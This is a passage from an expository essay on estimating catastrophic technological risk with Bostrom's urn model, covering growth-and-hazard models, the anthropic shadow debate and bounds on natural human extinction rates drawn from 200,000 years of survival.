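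Before anyone drew a ball, the chance of a black one in the first 1,000 draws was only 33 percent, because those draws were safe under the delayed hypothesis. After 500 safe draws, the risk over the next 1,000 is higher, because half of them fall in the part of the urn that is dangerous under that hypothesis.

A natural objection is that the delayed hypothesis is contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up a similar one in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Hardly anyone expects blue emeralds, though, because nothing about emeralds singles out that date.

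The example also gives no reason to single out the thousandth draw. Suppose the delayed hypothesis keeps its prior of one-third, but the danger is equally likely to begin after any draw from the first to the ten-thousandth. After 500 safe draws, the hypothesis has a probability of 49 percent, but the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws is only about 5 percent. So we cannot rule out a danger that starts later on the basis of the record, but a high forecast for the near future needs some reason to think the danger starts soon.

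Clancy gives such a reason for one technology, engineered viruses. His model assumes that the yearly risk from them will jump when science reaches a certain capability. He cites a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. Advances in biology and artificial intelligence could lower that obstacle. If they do, decades without an engineered pandemic are weak evidence about the risk afterward, just as the first 1,000 draws are weak evidence about later ones in the example.

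Clancy also uses forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half generalists with good forecasting records, debated such risks for months. Participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The specialists' median estimates were 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. The generalists' were 0.25, 1.5 and 4 percent.

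If we count from 2022, when the tournament took place, the specialists' answers imply a risk of about 0.15 percent a year until 2030, 0.34 percent from then until 2050 and 0.05 percent afterwards. The generalists' answers imply 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05 percent for the same periods. Both groups expected the yearly risk to rise after 2030, and the specialists' answers imply a steep fall after 2050. These rates are based on opinions rather than observed events, and they are rough because each answer is the median response to a separate question. Killing 1 percent of humanity is also far below Bostrom's threshold.

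### Hazard that changes with depth

The danger could also change gradually. The hazard of draw *k* is the chance that it is black if all the earlier draws were safe. If the hazard is proportional to *k* raised to some power *b*, then every draw is equally dangerous when *b* is 0. When *b* is 1, the thousandth draw is ten times as dangerous as the hundredth, and when *b* is 2, a hundred times as dangerous.

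As long as *b* is greater than −1, the hazards of the first *n* draws add up to roughly *n*ᵇ⁺¹/(*b* + 1), multiplied by a constant. For the first 2*n* draws, the total is 2ᵇ⁺¹ times as large. Subtracting the first half shows that the next *n* draws carry

2ᵇ⁺¹ − 1

times as much hazard as the first *n*. This ratio is 1 when *b* is 0, 3 when *b* is 1 and 7 when *b* is 2.

The table shows the resulting risk after 1,000 safe draws. Under the flat prior, every overall level of hazard is equally likely, as in Laplace's rule. The other column uses the earlier log-uniform prior, with a 10 percent probability that the urn is clean, and applies it to the average share of black balls in the first 1,000 draws.

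| *b* | Hazard of next 1,000 draws relative to first 1,000 | Risk, flat prior | Risk, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 88% | 13% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 8.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 4.5% |
| −1 | 0.09 | 8.5% | 0.6% |

When *b* is 1, the risk under the flat prior is the same as when the danger comes from pairs of technologies, because each new technology forms a pair with every earlier one. Under the log-uniform prior, moving from constant hazard to *b* = 2 triples the risk, but the choice of prior makes a larger difference in every row.

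If *b* is below −1, the total hazard of all future draws is finite, so civilization could go on inventing forever and possibly survive. With *b* = −2, all the draws after the thousandth together carry only 0.06 percent as much hazard as the first thousand. But a hazard that falls from the first draw is implausible, so if the hazard does fall, it probably rose first. Even with *b* = −1, the first 24 draws carry half the hazard of the first 1,000, which would make a few of the earliest tools as dangerous as the next 976 inventions combined.

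### Reasons to expect less danger later

Black balls might also be easier to reach than other balls, since destroying something often takes less understanding than protecting it, and governments have spent heavily on weapons. The record of safe draws would then be stronger evidence than it looks, because each draw would have been more likely than a random one to produce a black ball. If a black ball is *w* times as easy to reach as a safe one, and black balls are rare, then *n* safe draws provide about as much evidence as *wn* safe random draws. With *w* = 3, the upper limit on the black share after 1,000 safe draws falls from 0.3 to 0.1 percent.

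Nuclear technology partly fits this pattern. The bomb came in 1945, nine years before a nuclear power station first supplied a public grid. But nuclear physics came after thousands of years of tools that threatened no civilization. Destructive uses may come early within a field while the more dangerous fields come late. If so, the record as a whole does not overrepresent dangerous inventions.

The risk also depends on when protective inventions arrive. Bostrom argues that the order of inventions can make an important difference even if people will eventually invent everything possible. Ideally, a defense should come before the weapon it counters, and otherwise the gap should be as short as possible. Suppose a technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until somebody invents a defense. The total risk is 39 percent if the gap is 50 years, 5 percent if it is five years, and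 zero if the defense comes first. The number of inventions drawn from the urn would be the same in all three cases. Bostrom adds that trying to get defenses first offers little help where protection is much harder to develop than destruction.

Later technologies can also become safer even when new ideas arise at random. In *Exploring the conditions for sustainability with open-ended innovation*, Princepe, Quiñinao and colleagues (2025) model each innovation as a random draw of two numbers, one for how much it depends on labor and one for how much it uses the environment. Whether people adopt it depends on the state of the population and the environment at the time.

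The model has three possible outcomes. In the first, called the doomsday scenario, the environment collapses and the population grows without limit in a finite time. In the second, innovation continues freely while natural resources run out. In the third, new technologies replace dirtier old ones and the environment recovers. In this last outcome, the standard for adopting a technology gets steadily stricter, and every eightfold increase in the number of innovations halves the environmental damage that people will accept for a given productivity.

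The last outcome shows that hazard can fall even when invention is random, because adoption can filter which inventions come into use. Surprisingly, which outcome occurs depends on how technologies affect labor and population growth, not on how much environmental damage they do. However, the model covers gradual damage, which leaves time for this filtering. It is less reassuring about an invention that could destroy a civilization on its first use.

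### Order in models of growth and catastrophe

Economists who model growth and catastrophe together must assume something about how the danger changes as technology advances. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) makes the simplest assumption, which is that the annual risk stays constant. Society can use advanced artificial intelligence to grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries the same risk δ of ending human existence, so the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−δ*T*).

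Jones then asks how long people should take the gamble. If δ, the yearly risk of extinction, is 1 percent and the value of extra consumption declines slowly as people get richer, the best choice is to continue for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, the best choice is to stop at once. He says both values are made up. The model assumes that δ is constant and that people know it from the start, so surviving for 39 years gives them no reason to revise it.

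Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general formula that covers rising, flat and falling hazard. With no safety policy, the hazard at any moment is proportional to

*A*^α × *Ȧ*^ζ

where *A* is the level of technology and *Ȧ* is the speed at which it is rising. They suggest thinking of each one-unit increase in *A* as a draw from Bostrom's urn. The exponent α then has the same role as *b*. If it is positive, later draws are more dangerous than earlier ones. The exponent ζ is about the crowd of prospectors. If it is greater than 1, several new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together than when they arrive one after another.

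In this scheme, Jones's older "Russian roulette" model corresponds to α = −1 and ζ = 1. Each 1% increase in technology is then equally dangerous, while the hazard of a single new technology falls as 1/*A*. The hazard in that model is therefore flat if a draw is a 1% increase in technology, but falling if a draw is one technology. Any claim that inventions are getting more dangerous is ambiguous in the same way. If each new technology is as dangerous as the last, each doubling of technology is twice as dangerous as the one before.

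#### Danger that rises and then falls

In other growth models, the danger comes from living with advanced technology, not from inventing it. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that people may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. If risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research has steeply diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

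In the 2024 version with Trammell, the hazard rises with the level of technology if people give up a constant share of their possible consumption for safety. At first people are poor and value extra consumption so much that the best policy gives up none of it for safety, so the hazard rises. As in Jones's older model, they care more about safety as they get richer. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, spending on safety eventually brings the hazard down toward zero. The paper calls this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a hypothesis in economics that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

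One of their simulations shows how little we could learn about such a curve from a safe record. It begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rises to about 0.1 percent a year by 2024, for a total risk of only about 4 percent over those 75 years. It starts to fall around 2049, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 2024 onward is about 65 percent. A perfectly safe world would have been certain to get through the first 75 years, so surviving them favors perfect safety over the simulated world by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, even though the simulated world still faces a 35 percent chance of catastrophe. The numbers were chosen partly to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation is an illustration and not a forecast.

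The philosopher David Thorstad considers the 2020 model the best argument for a temporary period of danger, according to *Summary*, an online digest of one of his papers. But he objects that the model makes consumption the source of the risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism.

But the newer model assumes that people could always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Whether the hazard falls depends on governments choosing the best policy. The paper acknowledges this and cites other researchers who think actual policy is far from optimal. It also gives an example in which faster technology is fatal. Suppose safety improves with time, not with technology, so that after *t* years the hazard is the level of technology divided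 by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total future hazard is finite and civilization may survive. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Protective and destructive inventions can therefore arrive in the same order in both cases and still lead to opposite outcomes, because the destructive ones come sooner in the second.

### Telling rising hazard from falling hazard

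A run of safe draws cannot show by itself whether the hazard is rising or falling. When hazards are small, the probability of a safe record depends only on their total over all the draws. A safe record is therefore equally likely under rising, flat and falling hazards with the same total. More safe draws lower the plausible total, but they don't show how it is distributed across the draws.

Gray balls are more informative, because people can see when the harm happened. Suppose 12 of 1,000 past inventions led to disasters above some fixed size. If the hazard was flat, the average position of those 12 inventions in the sequence should be around 500, with a standard error of 83. The average should be around 667 if *b* is 1, 750 if *b* is 2 and 134 if *b* is −1. An average of 700 would be good evidence of rising hazard, since a flat hazard would produce an average that high less than 1 percent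 of the time. Reliability engineers use the same calculation, called the Laplace test, to check whether a machine's failures are becoming more frequent.

Real data would be harder to interpret. Historians know more about recent disasters than about ancient ones, which could make a flat hazard look as if it were rising. Harm that takes time to appear has the opposite effect, because the newest inventions have not yet done all their damage. A trend in disasters that kill thousands also might not hold for disasters that kill billions.

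Another useful measure is how many people, and how much money, it takes to kill a given number of others. If the smallest group able to kill a million people has been shrinking, technologies like Bostrom's easy nukes are getting closer, no matter how many safe inventions have been drawn. If the same attack or accident kills fewer people than it once did, because of vaccines or better warning systems, that suggests the hazard is falling. The hazard would stay flat only if the two trends roughly cancelled out.

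Spending on safety is a weaker sign. Clancy cites evidence that health takes a growing share of research in rich countries and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. We would expect both trends if societies were heading toward the falling part of a Kuznets curve. But higher spending doesn't show that risk is falling, and people might also spend more because the danger is growing.

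The most direct approach would be to find out what lies deeper in the tube. Ćirković thinks this can be done, because engineers develop technologies in steps, usually from established or neighboring ones. His map would be a tree, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, with the dangerous branches marked. He considers the objection that the tree is too complex to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted is probably only loosely connected to existing knowledge. He replies that engineers have often done what experts had declared impossible. That is a fair reason to try, but a partial map would probably be least reliable for inventions like the easy nukes, where a single unknown fact about nature makes familiar materials dangerous.

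## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

The calculations so far assume an outside observer who records the color of every ball and would survive a black one. Real people belong to the civilization that draws the balls, so if a black ball killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back over the history of invention will therefore find only safe draws, whether the urn held no black balls or held many and their ancestors were very lucky.

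A record of survival is subject to an observation selection effect, a limit on what people can observe set by the conditions they need to exist. Some writers conclude that a safe record is worthless as evidence to people who could not have seen any other. If these writers are right, a person's prior should not change, however many safe draws follow.

### The case for an anthropic shadow

Physicists have considered whether a particle collider could set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Such a disaster looks extremely unlikely, because more energetic collisions happen in nature all the time and life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that this reasoning gives a false sense of security, because observers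 will find themselves on a planet that has not yet been destroyed, however often catastrophes happen. Our survival, they write, does not even seem to rule out that something sterilizes the average cosmic neighborhood every 10,000 years, even though a planet's chance of lasting four billion years would then be one in a number with about 174,000 digits.

To get around the problem, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation as evidence instead of survival itself. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* by e^(−*t*/τ), the chance that a region had escaped destruction until then, where τ is the average time between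 catastrophes. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth did. They conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is longer than that.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent replied that the multiplication is valid only for catastrophes that can also stop a planet from forming. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, planets that formed early and late are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so we can't infer the rate from Earth's late formation. The objection does not seem to apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not planets had already formed there.

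*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the problem and tried to measure it. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already noted that we can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented us from being here.

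Their simplest model covers a single stretch of the past. A catastrophe happens in it with probability *P*, and people survive the catastrophe with probability *Q*. There are two ways for people to be here afterward. Either no catastrophe happened, with probability 1 − *P*, or one happened and they survived it, with probability *PQ*. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

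*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Dividing the true probability *P* by this figure gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter, the factor by which the survivors' history understates the danger:

η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years, and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, five have an eruption that people survive, and 45 end in extinction. Survivors exist in 55 of these histories and find an eruption in their past in five of them, or one in eleven. The true probability of an eruption, one-half, is 5.5 times as high.

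The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the bias affects a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, is uncertain enough, and has a frequency that scientists estimate mostly from traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere is largely free of the bias. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby space, without relying on the fact that Earth has avoided one.

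The paper is mainly about natural hazards, because deep history contains little information about dangers people create. But its reasoning would apply equally to inventions. A black ball that kills everyone is an event with *Q* = 0, so on this view the safe record should give us no confidence about such balls.

### Fishing nets and centenarians

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks all this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that whether we could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

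Thomas's main case, Supervolcano, is a version of the 2010 model. There is one person on Earth in each generation until life dies out. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack is the *n*th person. He knows *Q*, and he can count past eruptions in the rocks. Thomas says that Jack should expect *P* to be close to the frequency he observes, provided that *n* is large.

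An analogy with fishing seems to support the opposite answer. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that catches only fish longer than six inches. She can learn almost nothing about smaller fish from her catch, because she could not have caught any. In the same way, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past.

But suppose somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knew this. The large holes would then be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She still could not have caught a small fish, so this impossibility cannot be what made her first catch uninformative. In this version, unlike the first, the size of the holes depends on the fish in the pond.

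In Thomas's other example, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This proves nothing, because he chose them for having lived so long. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, it would be strong evidence for the diet.

Jack's evidence also has two parts, that he is the *n*th person and that no eruption before him was fatal. Once he knows that he is the *n*th person, he learns nothing more from the absence of fatal eruptions. But he still has to ask whether the existence of an *n*th person is evidence about *P*, just as Sarah has to ask about the holes in her net. It seems to be very good evidence, because long runs of generations are rare where deadly eruptions are common.

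### From a coin to a volcano

Neither analogy settles the question, because neither exactly matches Jack's situation. Thomas therefore starts with a case nobody disputes and changes one thing at a time.

In Ordinary Coin, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. If 40 percent of a large number of flips are heads, he should become confident that the chance of heads is close to 40 percent.

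Barking Dog adds Jacob's dog, Gemma, who has a known probability of barking each time she sees heads but stays silent throughout. Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, which would be evidence of few heads only if he hadn't already counted them. If there were ten heads, and each had a 10 percent chance of making her bark, the probability of silence was 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent, whether the coin was fair or heavily biased.

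In The Martians, eruptions replace heads and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies Earth's history. She finds some eruptions, none of them fatal. Thomas thinks she should reason exactly as Jacob does.

This step is the most contested because the eruptions, unlike Gemma's barking, affect how many people will ever live. On some theories, the number of people in a possible world affects how likely it is that one is living in it. Thomas answers that people should normally match their expectations to the known chances. He doesn't think everyday reasoning about a coin should depend on whether the toss will eventually affect the size of the population. He calls this view defensible but expects it to be controversial.

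The last step extends the argument from Jill to Jack. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past, while Jack could not. But they can know all the same facts about eruptions, and they can both know that Jack and Jill exist. Their knowledge then differs only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given everything else they know, these are the only two possibilities, whatever the value of *P*. Learning which one is true therefore gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate of *P*. So if Jill should trust the observed frequency, Jack should too.

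The comparison with Jill carries over to the urn because it does not depend on any special assumption about volcanoes. A Martian historian who watched people on Earth make 1,000 safe inventions would learn something about the black share. People on Earth who know the same history have no obvious reason to learn less from it.

### How the two effects cancel

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but says it applies to a different question from Jack's. It gives the frequency survivors should expect to find if they already know *P*, whereas Jack knows the frequency and wants to estimate *P*.

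Thomas sums up his answer in three claims:

- The long survival of life is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency is evidence for a true rate higher than itself.
- The two effects cancel, so overall the record supports a true rate close to the observed one.

To see the cancellation in a small example, suppose Jack is deciding between two values of *P*, one-half and one-eleventh, and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. There have been 11 generations and one eruption, which people survived.

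| Evidence | Chance if *P* = 1/2 | Chance if *P* = 1/11 | Which value it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, we would expect one eruption in 11 generations if the true probability were one-half, so this row alone suggests that the observed frequency is 5.5 times too low. But survival is far stronger evidence for the lower probability. The combined ratio is 72 to 1, the same as Jacob would get from one head in 11 ordinary coin flips.

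Thomas compares the error to that of a doctor who relies on a test result and ignores how common the disease is. By the time Jack counts the eruptions, his survival has already given him strong evidence that *P* is low.

The longer model in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same result, although Ćirković and colleagues do not draw it out. In that model there are *N* occasions for a disaster. Each disaster happens with probability α and, if it happens, kills everyone with probability β. The probability that people survive and find *k* disasters in their past is

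(*N* choose *k*) × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

where "*N* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* occasions out of *N*. The deadliness β appears only in the last factor, which does not contain α. With the uniform prior that the paper uses, the average estimate of α is therefore (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), whatever β is. This is Laplace's rule, with no correction for the shadow.

Thomas also reconsiders vacuum decay. He uses the fact that our region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years to get a lower limit of about 4.5 billion years for the average time between catastrophes. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit at the same 95 percent level is 2.5 billion. On his analysis, they discarded good evidence in trying to avoid the shadow, which made their limit weaker than it needed to be.

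### Treating survival as certain

Toby Crisford had made much the same argument by August 2022, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But once they have counted the catastrophes, they learn nothing more about the rate from the color of the sky, for the same reason that Jacob learns nothing from Gemma's silence.

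Anyone defending the anthropic shadow has to explain why existing differs, as evidence, from seeing a blue sky. One way is to treat our existence as certain under every hypothesis, on the grounds that nobody could observe the alternative. The likelihood of survival is then always 1, so survival is never evidence for any hypothesis over another.

Crisford tests this idea with a version of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence, you still have no idea which gun you are holding, and you should not mind switching to the other one for a second round. But a player who plans to switch has to use the dangerous gun in one of the rounds, so the chance of surviving both is about one in 1,000, compared with about one-half for a player who keeps the same gun. A player who wants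 to live should therefore act as if survival were evidence, though this does not prove that it is evidence in some deeper sense.

One commenter, Jonas Moss, first objected that we have to condition on our own existence because we can never find ourselves not existing. After the exchange about roulette, Moss conceded that it looks incoherent to ignore the possibility of death when learning about the guns but consider it when choosing between them. Moss later withdrew the objection but remained uneasy about treating nonexistence as something a person could have observed.

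Thomas's paper led to a similar exchange in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shared the paper. Will Howard described a game much like the urn. Jack draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if he draws red. After an unknown number of draws, the game master lets him choose between drawing once more and taking a fixed 10 percent risk of death. Every Jack who reaches this choice has seen no red balls, so he will think red is rare and draw again, even if the jar is full of red balls. Howard concluded that Jack should distrust his record and stay close to his prior.

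A simple example shows why this is wrong. Suppose 1,000 Jacks have jars with 1 percent red balls and 1,000 have jars with 20 percent, and each must draw ten times before choosing between another draw and a fixed 10 percent risk of death. About 904 of the first group and 107 of the second survive the ten draws. If all the survivors draw again, about nine in the first group and 21 in the second die, or 3 percent of all the survivors. If they all take the fixed risk, 10 percent die. Survivors with dangerous jars make a mistake by drawing again, but there are few of them, and ordinary updating already accounts for exactly how many. Howard withdrew his objection after writing a simulation of his game.

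The other replies in that discussion mostly supported Thomas. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that the paper was the first to explain both why the shadow seems real and why it isn't. Another commenter worked through a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is either one-half or one-tenth, with equal priors, and the world has survived one year. Ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to 5/14, or about 36 percent.

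Jessica Taylor, in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose the chance that the war would end in human extinction was either 99 percent or 10 percent, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. People alive afterward should favor the lower risk by 90 to 1, because survival was 90 times as probable under it. Taylor shows that the two best-known rules for reasoning about one's place among observers agree on this when there is only one inhabited world.

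Some informal writing still relies on the anthropic shadow, including akarlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), where a commenter compared the idea to believing that the power of the soul protects civilization from extinction. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) takes the ordinary view of a similar case. If Alice survives a calamity, her survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity did too.

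The case for ordinary updating is much stronger, at least for a single civilization considered on its own. The main remaining way to defend the shadow is to assume that very many planets are inhabited and to compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of history.

### The two views applied to the urn

The two views can lead to very different probabilities. Suppose a black ball would kill everyone, and give equal prior probabilities to two urns, one with no black balls and one in which 1 percent of the balls are black. The probability of drawing 500 safe balls from the second urn is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66 percent. After 500 safe draws, ordinary updating therefore lowers the probability of that urn from 50 percent to about 0.65 percent. Someone who takes survival as given would keep it at 50 percent, because survivors would be certain to see a safe record with either urn.

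The forecast chance of a black ball in the next 500 draws is about 0.65 percent on the first view and nearly 50 percent on the second.

The next table makes the same comparison after 1,000 safe draws, using three of the earlier priors for an unknown black share.

| Prior | Risk in next 1,000 draws, ordinary updating | Risk in next 1,000 draws, survival taken as given |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 99.9% |
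| 10% on no black balls, rest uniform | 0.4% | 90% |
| 10% on no black balls, rest log-uniform | 4.5% | 33% |

The last column gives the forecasts a person would have made before the first draw. With Laplace's prior, the forecast for the next ball would still be an even chance of black after a million safe draws. Defenders of the shadow could reasonably reject that prior, but replacing it would not let them learn from survival. They would have to rely entirely on other evidence, such as near misses and what scientists know about how particular inventions work.

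When survivors update in the ordinary way, their safe record is no stronger as evidence than it was for the outside observer. It is still weak evidence against rare black balls, and rejecting the anthropic shadow does not resolve the doubts about counting draws, delayed harm or the order of inventions.

### Black balls that leave witnesses

Even if the shadow were real, it would not apply to most of what Bostrom means by a black ball. A catastrophe that killed 15 percent of people, his threshold for devastation, would leave 6.8 billion survivors, and their historians would certainly notice it. The absence of such an event from our history is therefore ordinary evidence, like the absence of a fatal crash from an airline's record.

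Many black balls might make extinction possible but not certain. Consider the two urns again, with equal priors and 500 safe draws, and suppose that each black ball has a fixed probability of killing everyone. Otherwise it devastates the world but leaves people to record it. A person who takes survival as given can still learn from the absence of survivable catastrophes from the record.

| Chance that a black ball kills everyone | Probability of the urn with 1% black balls, survival taken as given |
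|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 100% | 50% |

If one black ball in ten would cause extinction, the choice between the two views hardly affects the result. It makes a large difference only when nearly every black ball would cause extinction. That is the case under the forum post's definition of a black ball as an invention that leads to human extinction, but not under Bostrom's threshold.

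Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a similar point about nuclear war. A nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If such wars were very common among civilizations like ours, most people would live after at least one and find evidence of mass deaths in the ground. We find no such evidence, and the shadow cannot explain its absence.

Witnesses also need to be able to keep records. A catastrophe that killed 99.9 percent of people today would leave eight million alive, but their descendants might become unable to work out what had happened. Such events would fall partly in the shadow, if there is one, but an event at Bostrom's threshold almost certainly would not.

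### What 200,000 years without extinction show

The best numerical test of the effect comes from research on natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant chance μ of wiping us out each year, the probability of lasting *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They ask how high μ could be before our survival became too improbable.

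An annual extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 gives a 10 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years, and a risk of 1 in 14,000 gives a one-in-a-million chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000.

They worried that the anthropic shadow might make these bounds too low. Early humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing or science before they could study their own past. Anyone able to do the calculation would then find a long history behind them, however dangerous the world was. To test this, they modeled how long humans take to become observers who can study their past, and recalculated the bounds assuming that humans had become such observers.

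In the simplest model, the change can happen at any time with a constant probability. The table gives the resulting bounds as extinctions per 100,000 years.

| Average time needed to become observers | Rate at which survival has a 10% relative likelihood | Rate at which it has a one-in-a-million relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| 20,000 years | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Far longer than 200,000 years | 1.9 | 8.3 |

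Even in the worst case, the stricter bound rises by only about 20 percent and the looser one less than doubles, because survivors in a very dangerous world would also have become observers unusually early. Suppose extinction comes after 1,000 years on average, and becoming an observer normally takes a million years. The few populations that become observers before dying out will do so in about 1,000 years, so they will look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

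In two other models, the change becomes more likely over time or requires several steps. The results are similar unless early observers are almost impossible, as they are when becoming an observer takes a fixed time. If it always took 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and the bound with a 10 percent likelihood would weaken to about 1 in 2,200 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible. If the average time to extinction were 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million. Anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept that people might have become observers early by luck. The archaeological record suggests that the timing did vary. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa were making them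 164,000 years ago.

They also checked their bounds against species whose survival had little effect on whether we would exist to study them. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 556,000 per year. That is well below both bounds based on 200,000 years of survival, but above the tighter bound of 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo* as a whole. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years.

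The Toba eruption fits this picture better than the shadow. Ćirković and colleagues described it as perhaps the one natural catastrophe that nearly ended humanity, citing research that it may have reduced the population to about 1,000 people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that humanity came so close to extinction. If our ancestors had repeatedly survived against terrible odds, we would expect to find more signs of near-extinctions.

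Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary even in the fixed-time model. The correction treats the fact that humans became observers as background knowledge and counts only what their age adds to it as evidence. But if becoming an observer takes 195,000 years, surviving long enough to become one is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes all the evidence, the likelihood is again e^(−μ*t*), multiplied by a factor that does not depend on μ, so the bounds return to their original values.

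#### Why the natural record does not cover inventions

The bounds from the natural record apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they can't be extended to technology. Asteroids threatened people 100,000 years ago much as they do now, so every year since then is evidence about asteroids. But the years before nuclear weapons and engineered viruses existed are not evidence about how dangerous those are. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude dangers that become possible only after people develop a certain technology.

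New conditions can also make an old danger worse. People might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The natural record can still show how much modern conditions would have to increase the risk. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

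Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risks people create are already much larger than the natural ones. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would lead to extinction. The risk of extinction that year would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, but nothing in the 200,000-year record contradicts them.

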